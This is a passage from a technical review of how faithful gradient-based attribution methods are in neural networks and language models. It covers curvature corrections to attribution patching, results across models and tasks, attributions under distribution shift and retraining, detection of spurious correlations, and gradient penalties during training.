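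They then tested the selected features together by setting everything outside the selection to its average value and measuring how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, whereas preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. The test left the earliest layers intact because components there tend to handle specific words that differ between the two sets of sentences.

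### Curvature in the rest of the network

The softmax repair deals with the first nonlinear step after the component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from further downstream. They write the true effect as

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation, and Φ is whatever remains. H describes the curvature of everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang compared this with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function in three models. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

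Their *reliability score* compares the second-order term with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the a² example this is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, which equals the error as a fraction of the estimate. A score near 1 means the second-order term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it or double it. If Φ is at most a fraction α of the second-order term, the relative error lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. Users don't know α in advance, so in practice the score is only a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

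The second-order term can also correct the gradient estimate. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, without computing the whole matrix H. For large replacements, Zhang and Wang split the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². If M(a) = a³ and a changes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 7. The gradient alone gives 3, one corrected step gives 6 and two give 6.75, so doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

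### Results by model and task

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their three tasks were the name task above, a date task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and factual recall.

| Task and model | Gradient estimate | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | IG, ten points |
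|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Dates, GPT-2 | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Dates, Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
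| Dates, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On the name task, the five-step correction removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. In that model, the change in activation was too large for a single step, which overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% with every method.

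The factual results are puzzling because IG should be nearly exact here. Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time, and when only one head changes, its IG score equals the effect of replacing it, given enough points. Yet on the factual tasks, IG and the five-step correction agreed to within half a percentage point while both were far from the measured effects. On the name task with Pythia-410M, IG's error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. If neglected curvature were the cause, the error should have kept shrinking as points were added. It seems more likely that the estimates and the measurements cover different things, though Zhang and Wang don't identify such a mismatch. The table is therefore weak evidence that factual recall is inherently harder to estimate.

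The comparison also can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of replacement, because the name task used a natural change of names while the factual and date tasks replaced the third token with a random one. In a separate test with natural changes to factual prompts, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", one corrected step reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. Averages over all heads can hide large errors in the few that matter most. On factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B, the correction cut the median error by 79% when the replacement activations came from other prompts, a far larger improvement than the table shows for the top five heads.

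A large error in a gradient estimate could leave head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) out of a circuit. The head detects repeated tokens, which helps the model work out that John has already appeared as the giver. Its true effect on the name task was 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. That recovers only about two-fifths of the missing effect, but the head's reliability score of 1.32 was a sign that it needed checking. The correction also raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 from 95% to 100%. Across all heads, it barely changed how well the ranking matched the true one.

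### When the cheap estimate becomes a share

For attention heads, IG can take more computation than the activation patching it approximates. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching each one takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Running ten-point IG on one head at a time takes 10,240 forward and backward passes, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task. Gradient methods save computation only when a few passes cover many components.

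Moving the components together changes what is measured, however. Suppose M = a₁a₂ and patching moves each activation from 1 to 2. Patching either one alone raises the output by 1, and the gradient estimate is also 1. If both move together, the output rises from 1 to 4, and IG gives each a share of 1.5. EAP-IG, a common method for finding circuits, moves all the activations together, so its scores are shares of a joint change. The second-order correction may have the same problem, because an appendix describes reading the corrections for all components from one shared product Hδ. In the example, this would add ½ to each gradient estimate, changing it from the exact effect of patching one activation to the IG share of 1.5.

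Shares may suit researchers who want to patch many edges at once. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, keeps the highest-scoring edges at a range of circuit sizes and patches the rest. It measures both how well the resulting circuits perform the task and how closely they match the full model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang ran it on six combinations of model and task, scoring each edge separately. Their five-step method beat attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name task, where EAP-IG had the best performance score, 3.29 against 2.15, and attribution patching came closest to the full model's behaviour.

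### Changing the backward pass or the model

When attention to one token falls, the softmax shifts the weight to others, which may carry the same information, so the gradient can understate the first token's importance. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, removes the part of the softmax gradient that reflects this compensation. In the tests by Zhang and Wang, GIM had a higher top-five error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, including 54.71% against 18.07% for GPT-2 on names. GIM may still achieve its own aim of finding faithful circuits. A real patch lets the softmax compensate, so an estimate that leaves out the compensation may describe a head's role well but give a poor prediction of the effect of patching it.

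RelP replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Zhang and Wang credit it with finding more faithful circuits, but left it out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

*Circuit tracing*, a method from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLPs with learned features and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt. The remaining connections between features are linear, so the gradient gives exact attributions within this substitute model. However, freezing can hide part of a change's effect on the original model. In the a² example, if we write a² as a × a and freeze the first factor at 1, the substitute is 1 × a. Moving a from 1 to 2 changes the substitute's output by 1, as its gradient predicts, but changes the original output by 3. Researchers therefore still need to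 intervene on the original model to find out whether the two behave alike.

### A robot model where the estimates failed

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared gradient estimates with the results of activation patching in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched layers in the part of each model that generates the movement. Estimated and true effects correlated strongly for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but not significantly for π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49).

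Directional words caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the directional changes raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not significant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. The output score may also have contributed. It was the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which has a slope near zero when the prediction is close to the target, as with KL divergence. Wulff and Cangelosi also patched the attention output of whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues warn that linear estimates may be less accurate for such large units than for single heads or neurons. The two models were tested the same way, so a good result on one model is no reason to skip the check on another.

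### Features explained through a probe

For sparse autoencoder features, the evidence seems to conflict. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 on the name task. Even without the correction, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found much weaker agreement in GPT-2 for the sentiment of film reviews. They added a fixed amount to each of 116 features and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. When the classifier being explained was a small neural network, the sizes of the IG scores and the effects correlated at only 0.278, and the signs of the scores did not track the direction of the effects (−0.046).

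Zhang and Wang took gradients of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed took gradients of a *probe*, a separate classifier trained to predict sentiment from the features, and then measured effects on the language model. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without making the model more likely to write "wonderful", so an attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test.

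Averaging probably explains part of the failure on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's IG score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline, which here was the average over 100 training sentences. The researchers averaged the scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. Across that many sentences the differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average is largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone, which don't involve this difference, had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. Scores for single sentences also had a weak positive relationship with direction, about 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network among active features.

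In the study, attributions were best at identifying the features whose activation had changed when the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. The AUROC was 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deleted a sentiment word instead, the best AUROC was 0.520. The model's output usually moved in the expected direction after a deletion, so the word did affect it. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect individually.

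### What activation patching assumes

All these tests treat the result of activation patching as correct, but that result depends on the replacement value. Patching from a prompt with different names tests only what differs between the prompts. A head that recognises that someone is giving a drink may have the same activation in both, in which case its measured effect is zero even if the task depends on it. Replacing the activation with zero would detect that head, but could also put the model into an unusual state. Marks and colleagues use zero when they have no matching prompt. Zero is a more natural replacement for sparse features, most of which are inactive on any given text, than for a head whose output is rarely zero.

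The replacement value also affects how accurate the gradient estimate is. For GPT-2 on the name task, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.9% with activations from other prompts and 13.2% with zeros. On Pythia-410M, zeros gave the lower error, at 9.4% compared with 13.3% for activations from other prompts.

The result of patching also depends on its direction. *Noising* puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, which tests whether a component is necessary given everything else. *Denoising* puts the original activation into the altered run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If the model's answer depends on the larger output, noising either head alone has no effect because the other still outputs 1, but denoising either one fully restores the answer.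 If the answer depends on the smaller output, noising either head destroys it, and denoising one alone has no effect.

Later components can also compensate for a patch. If another head takes over when the first one changes, the output barely changes, even though the first head contributed to it in the original run. Kramár and colleagues note that activation patching can therefore give a low score to a component with a large *direct effect*, which is its effect on the output that doesn't pass through later components. The direct effect is easier to compute, but it misses components that affect the output only through others. For example, a head at an earlier token can influence the next word only through later components that use its output, so its direct effect is zero.

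Averaging over prompts can also hide components. Kramár and colleagues saw some that had a real effect for one name and almost none for the rest. Such a component has a small average effect but could still determine the answer for that name.

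## Faithfulness measured on shifted data

Most tests of attributions use inputs that resemble the training data. But a company may use a classifier trained on film reviews to classify restaurant reviews, and a bank may keep using a fraud detector after its customers' habits have changed. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*. Attributions that are faithful on data like the training data may not stay faithful after such a shift.

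### What a shift can change

A shift in the data doesn't change the network. The gradient at a new input is still the exact local sensitivity there, and IG scores still add up to the difference in output from the baseline. But people can go wrong by applying conclusions from the old inputs to the new ones.

Take f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1), and suppose that x₂ stays below 1 throughout the training data. These are the results for x₂ at a familiar value and at a new one:

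| Quantity for x₂ | x₂ = 0.5 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in output when x₂ is set to 0 | 0 | 2 |

The attributions to x₂ are correctly zero on all the training data, but the model does use x₂ on other inputs. At x₂ = 3, for example, x₂ adds 2 to the output. Computing attributions for more training examples would not reveal this, because the function g = x₁ has the same outputs and attributions on all of them. Distinguishing f from g requires inputs with x₂ above 1.

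The accuracy of a gradient estimate can change too. On the training data, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting x₂ to 0. At x₂ = 3, it predicts that the output will fall by 3, but the output falls by only 2 because the slope changes at x₂ = 1. A developer who has checked gradient estimates against the effects of actually replacing inputs on familiar data needs to repeat the check on the new data.

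Some methods, such as Expected Gradients, take their baseline from the data. If the baseline is updated after a shift, the same input to the same model can get a different score, because the model's output for that input is compared with a different average output.

Explanations that imitate a model can fail under distribution shift in a way that gradients don't. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model that outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and an explanation that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. While x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, the explanation matches every prediction. If they become independent, and each is positive half the time, it matches only half of them. The gradient of a smoothed version of this model would give x₁ a score of zero even while the inputs were correlated, because the gradient depends on the function and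 not on which inputs are common.

### Reviews from another source

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested gradient methods under shift in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They fine-tuned a BERT model on each of six sets of reviews, divided into two groups of three. The first group was SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of restaurants and other businesses). The second was Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each model on reviews from its own source (in-domain) and, without further training, on the other two sets in its group (out-of-domain), which gave 12 out-of-domain combinations. The attribution methods were IG, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, attention weights and *scaled attention*, which multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to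 that weight. They used a random ranking of the words as a control.

They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a normalised form, averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. If p is the probability of the model's original answer and the empty text has every embedding set to zero, then

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

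They also reversed sufficiency, so higher is better on both measures.

They expected the scores to fall out of domain. Instead, many rose. For IG, comprehensiveness was higher than in-domain in 8 of the 12 combinations. But the scores of the random ranking often rose as well, and nobody would say that a random ranking had become more faithful. For the model trained on Yelp, the results were:

| Test data | IG | Random ranking | IG ÷ random | IG − random |
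|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.26 | 0.05 |

The score may have risen partly because the formula divides by the gap between the model's confidence on the full text and on the empty text, which shrinks when the model is less sure of an unfamiliar text. Suppose masking some words lowers the model's confidence by 0.1, and its confidence on the empty text is 0.5. If its confidence on the full text is 0.9, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it starts at 0.7, the same fall gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Text length may matter too, since SST has single sentences and IMDB has whole reviews. In their own test, Basu and Chakraborty saw smaller differences on long film reviews than on short ones.

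Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging an attribution by how far it exceeds the random ranking. This removes the most misleading rises, but it leaves open whether to divide by the random ranking's score or subtract it. Dividing makes IG look less faithful out of domain in 10 of the 12 combinations, while subtracting makes it look less faithful in 6 and more faithful in 3. For the Yelp model, the two calculations give changes in opposite directions. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the ratio of 1.33 could be anything from 1.24 to 1.43 before rounding, and the change in any one row means little. The evidence that IG generally becomes less faithful out of domain is therefore weak, and the evidence that it becomes more faithful is weaker.

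On sufficiency, IG beat the random ranking by only 0.01 to 0.05 in domain and by 0 to 0.04 out of domain. When the Yelp model classified SST sentences, both scored 0.41.

Scaled attention did best on both measures in every combination. With the Yelp model on IMDB, its comprehensiveness was 0.34, compared with 0.24 for IG. Scaled attention also uses a gradient, but applies it to the attention weights inside the model rather than to the word embeddings, so the poor results for IG and gradient times input are not evidence against gradients in general.

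Some examples show models relying on different words for the same text. For the review "Work great and sound good", scaled attention picked out "sound good" in the models trained on instruments and music, but mostly "Work great" in the model trained on groceries. For the film-review phrase "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both models trained on film reviews had "funny" among their top words, while the Yelp model's top word was "behavior". Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that models carry over cues from the domain they were trained on, though a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

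#### The same test on a differently trained model

In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated this comparison with a BERT model trained to resist small input changes and to match its attention to IG scores. For the version trained on SST, IG's comprehensiveness was 2.0 times the random score on SST and 3.1 times on IMDB. With the ordinary BERT model, the ratio had fallen from 1.4 on SST to 1.2 on IMDB. The effect of a shift on IG's faithfulness thus depends on the model as well as the data.

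The random ranking is just as necessary for comparing two models. On the instrument reviews, the new training raised IG's sufficiency from 0.17 to 0.58, but it also raised the random ranking's score from 0.16 to 0.52. Most of IG's gain therefore came from the new model's tendency to keep its answer when given only a fragment of the text, whichever words the fragment contained.

### Text from later years

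Data from a single source can also shift over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models on the earlier part of six datasets, then tested each model on held-out text from the same period and on two sets of later text. For news articles, the training data ran from 2004 to 2006, and the later tests used articles from 2007 and early 2008. The other tasks were checking short factual claims (X-FACT), spotting misinformation (FactCheck) and rating reviews from Yelp and two Amazon categories. The study evaluated eight attribution methods, including IG, gradient times input, LIME and two approximations to Shapley values based on gradients or DeepLIFT.

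They divided every score by the score of a random ranking, so 1 means no better than chance. The table compares the original period with the latest one. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms. The last two columns each give two numbers, one for gradient times input and one for IG, with the lower one first.

| Dataset | F1, same period | F1, latest | Comprehensiveness ÷ random, same period | Comprehensiveness ÷ random, latest |
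|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.1 | 85.5 | 1.97, 2.00 | 1.99, 2.04 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 | 38.2 | 1.19, 1.22 | 1.10, 1.15 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 | 73.5 | 1.95, 1.96 | 0.91, 1.00 |
| Amazon music | 69.3 | 58.2 | 1.76, 2.11 | 1.73, 2.14 |
| Amazon groceries | 69.6 | 68.1 | 1.55, 1.62 | 1.57, 1.64 |
| Yelp | 60.3 | 61.0 | 1.65, 1.66 | 1.63, 1.65 |

Faithfulness did not fall along with accuracy, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues had expected. On Amazon music, F1 fell by 11 points, but the two gradient methods kept their lead over the random ranking. On FactCheck, F1 rose slightly, but the lead disappeared. Faithfulness did not change in a consistent direction across all eight methods and both measures. On Yelp, for example, the sufficiency of IG and gradient times input rose from about 1.4 to 1.6 times the random score.

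Attention-based methods also collapsed on FactCheck. Scaled attention fell from 2.85 to 1.06 and plain attention from 2.67 to 1.18. Because every good method lost its lead at once, a likely cause is a change in how the model responds to missing words, though the study doesn't identify a cause. The content of the stories did change. The words that scaled attention highlighted most often included "web", "site" and "published" in the earlier period, and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest.

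Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match the world, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, so there is no general reason for the two to rise and fall together. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve gradients. It trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices in areas with the middle 80% of incomes, then trained a linear model to imitate the network. In those areas, the linear model's error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the richest tenth of areas, which neither had trained on, its error was 0.086 lower, but predicting prices better than the network did not show that it described the network well.

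#### Can sufficiency be trusted?

Zhao and colleagues also checked sufficiency by training a second classifier to reproduce the original model's predictions from the highlighted words alone. One would expect this classifier to do better with highlights that are more sufficient. On later Yelp reviews, it reproduced about 80% of the predictions from DeepLIFT's highlights but only 55% from those of gradient times input, although gradient times input had the higher sufficiency. They conclude that sufficiency can't be trusted on later data and is doubtful even on data from the training period.

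That conclusion goes too far, because sufficiency measures how the original model responds to a fragment, while the second classifier, like the retrained networks in ROAR, can learn from clues that the original model doesn't use.

### Images and internal features

More recent work on shift mostly tests other kinds of explanation. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, studied methods that pick out a small set of image regions. They use gradients to estimate how uncertain the network is, but they don't test gradient attributions. One of their baselines is HSIC, which scores regions by the statistical dependence between the region and the output. For a network trained on a set of bird photographs called CUB, it gave these results:

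| Test images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.684 | 0.065 |
| North American birds | 0.372 | 0.034 |
| Photographs without animals | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| CUB with noise and distortions | 0.142 | 0.025 |

Insertion scores fell under shift, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that explanations get worse. Every deletion score also fell, which counts as an improvement. Lower confidence could produce both drops, because each score is an average of the network's probability for the class. If the network is half as confident at every step, both scores halve, even if the ranking of the regions is as good as before. The results for the North American birds are close to this, with insertion falling to 54% of its original value and deletion to 53%. The other two rows fit less well, so the ranking may have become worse there. Without a random ranking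 for comparison, we can't tell from the scores whether lower confidence or a worse ranking caused the changes.

Shift can cause a different problem for attributions to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations on one collection of text, and those features may describe activations on other text poorly. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, say that this problem has had little systematic study. In their account, activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a shift can rotate those directions away from the ones the learned features cover. Suppose, in two dimensions, that all training activations lie along one line and all new activations lie along another at 30° to it. Features that cover only the first line miss sin²(30°),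 or 25%, of each new activation's squared length. Even an exact gradient with respect to these features does not measure what the missing part contributes to the output.

Their remedy rotates the features towards the new directions and then refits them, leaving the language model and the strength of each feature's activation unchanged. They tried it on text published after the models' training data, on financial filings and on prompts designed to provoke false statements. For GPT-2 on these prompts, removing the top 32 features had a normalised effect on the output of 0.737 with the original features and 0.963 with the adapted ones. Better alignment alone isn't enough, because rotating the features without refitting them brought the geometric mismatch to zero but lowered the effect to about 0.44.

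These comparisons show that features can be improved for shifted text, but not how much the shift had harmed the original features, because the main tests don't include those features' scores on familiar text. An example from Lim and colleagues shows how much an attribution can depend on the features. For a prompt that should lead to "American", they added up three features' direct contributions to nationality words, relative to other words. The total was −0.55 with the original versions of the features and +1.39 with the adapted versions. The features were equally active in both cases, and the language model hadn't changed.

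### Current language models

The direct evidence on gradient attributions on shifted data comes mainly from BERT classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models and don't generate text. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing gradient attributions for a current language model on familiar and shifted data.

The results closest to a test on shifted data are from Basu and Chakraborty, who ran their comparison with random words on seven models in six languages. In French, the gradient's win rate for the model LFM2 was 73.4%, compared with 59.6% for attention. In German, the gradient's win rate for the model Qwen was 80.4%, compared with 82.7% for attention. Gradient scores can therefore beat random words outside English. But a change of language is a shift only if the model had seen little of that language in training, and the win rates don't show whether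 it had. Huang and Chan developed a gradient method for models that generate text, but their faithfulness test addresses the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, not a change in the data.

Text published after a model's training data was collected would allow a more direct test. The older and newer texts would need to be similar in length and topic, and each attribution would need to be compared with a random ranking on both. Otherwise, differences in the texts or in the model's confidence could change the score, as they could in the studies of reviews.

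### When a new model replaces the old one

Organisations often respond to shift by retraining the model, and their existing explanations then describe a model that is no longer in use. In the earlier example, if x₂ stays below 1 in the first dataset, training might produce the model x₁, which ignores x₂. Retraining on data with larger values of x₂ might produce x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1). The old attribution of zero to x₂ is correct for the old model at every input, but it is wrong for the new model whenever x₂ is above 1.

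*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how well old explanations fit new models on card-payment data. The detector is an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random and flags transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest. The explanation method, ExIFFI, credits the features used in those splits and doesn't use gradients. Ozechi trained a detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. In each period, more than half of the 376 features had a different distribution from the training data, although tests found no change in how the features related to fraud.

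To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features of each transaction with their median values in the training data and recorded how much the detector's score changed. For the original detector, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. Ozechi attributes this to drift. But when a detector was trained only on the last period, its score also changed less in that period (2.89%) than in the first (3.06%). The decline therefore can't come only from the data moving away from what the detector was trained on. Replacing features with their medians may change the score less for later transactions.

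The comparison between old and new models is more informative because it uses the same transactions for both. Ozechi trained successors on all the data up to each period, then replaced either the five features ranked highest by the old explanation or the five ranked highest by the successor's own. Replacing the first set had 72–77% of the effect of replacing the second, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five random features. The gap between the old and new explanations didn't widen over the four periods. Old explanations were still useful for identifying which features mattered, but they were not a substitute for new ones. The study covers one dataset and one kind of detector, so the percentages may not carry over to gradients of neural networks.

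For gradient methods, there is evidence on whether two models' scores agree, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared word rankings from a model trained on the same source as the test data with those from a model trained on another source. The rankings from IG and gradient times input were strongly correlated for every pair of datasets, while those from scaled attention and DeepLIFT were not. Yet the words that scaled attention and DeepLIFT highlighted were the most useful for training a new classifier. They conclude that a low correlation means less attachment to misleading patterns in the training data. That is doubtful, because two models that had each learned the quirks of their own data would also rank words differently. The strong correlation for IG may have a simpler cause. Both models started from the same pretrained BERT, so their word embeddings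 are nearly the same, and IG and gradient times input both multiply the gradient by those embeddings. The randomisation tests on images showed that multiplying by the input can make attributions look alike even when the models differ.

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) studies how to keep explanations stable when a model is retrained on shifted data. Low-curvature activation functions and a strong penalty on large weights both helped, and SmoothGrad was the most stable method tested. Low curvature plausibly helps because it makes the gradient change slowly, so a small change in the model is less likely to alter it sharply. Stability is useful to someone who has acted on an explanation, such as a loan applicant who has paid off a debt to improve a later application. But it does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a method that gave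 every model the same map would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about any of them.

Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every model update if the explanations have to describe current decisions accurately. Gradient methods take so little computation that there is little reason not to. The old model is still worth keeping, because a customer who disputes last year's decision needs an explanation of the model that made it.

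## Whether attributions predict or improve performance on shifted data

Before the data change, developers would like to know whether a model relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a network is trained to detect arthritis from knee X-rays, and most of the arthritic knees in its training data come from one hospital, which puts a tag on its images. The network may learn to rely on the tag and then fail at other hospitals. If attributions show what the network relies on, the tag should stand out on the attribution map. If training can shift the attributions from the tag to the knee, the network should also do better at other hospitals. Experiments testing both expectations have had mixed results.

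### Finding a feature nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a misleading signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognise ten breeds of dog.

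To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes, and counted how many moved to the signal's class. They called a network *spurious* if more than 85% moved, and *normal* if fewer than 10% did for every signal. They then compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are results for bone age:

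| Maps compared | Gradient, tag | IG, tag | Gradient, blur | IG, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the signal, and an ideal map marking only the signal | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spurious and normal networks, on images without the signal | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Spurious and normal networks, on images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

If a user already suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it, the maps will mostly mark it. They did not mark the blur, which is a property of many pixels together. The evidence on blur is weaker than it looks, because another appendix table, apparently for the same comparison, gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92.

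A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps for these images give no warning. But a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. The study doesn't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ, so we can't tell whether the signal caused the difference. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because a developer usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

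The maps also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps from the normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than those from the spurious networks (0.71). A network can be sensitive to a tag's sharp edges without those edges changing its answer.

The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model. For networks that relied on spurious signals, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used a method that tests a concept chosen by the user.

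*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. In either case, once someone suspects that the model relies on the tag, pasting it onto other images and counting the changed predictions tests this more directly than an attribution map does.

### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradients to correct a model during training. An expert marks the features that should not matter, setting Aₙᵢ to 1 if feature i is irrelevant in example n and to 0 otherwise. The training loss is then

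L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and pₙₖ is the predicted probability. The second penalises gradients on the marked features, and the third penalises large weights θⱼ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the model is confident. They advise setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equal. Tuning λ₁ for accuracy on held-out data can fail if those data contain the same misleading feature.

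One test used MNIST digits with a grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test data it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and only 55% of the test images. Penalising gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as the network reached on plain MNIST.

In another test, the researchers attached four measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours, so that either set could predict the class. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. This is good evidence that the network no longer depended on them, because the researchers changed the inputs rather than only looking at the gradients.

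The choice of penalised features also mattered. In a set of small coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer, one about the corner pixels and the other about the top row. Penalising everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners slowed learning until there were enough examples. A general smoothing effect would not explain this difference.

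### Better accuracy without better maps

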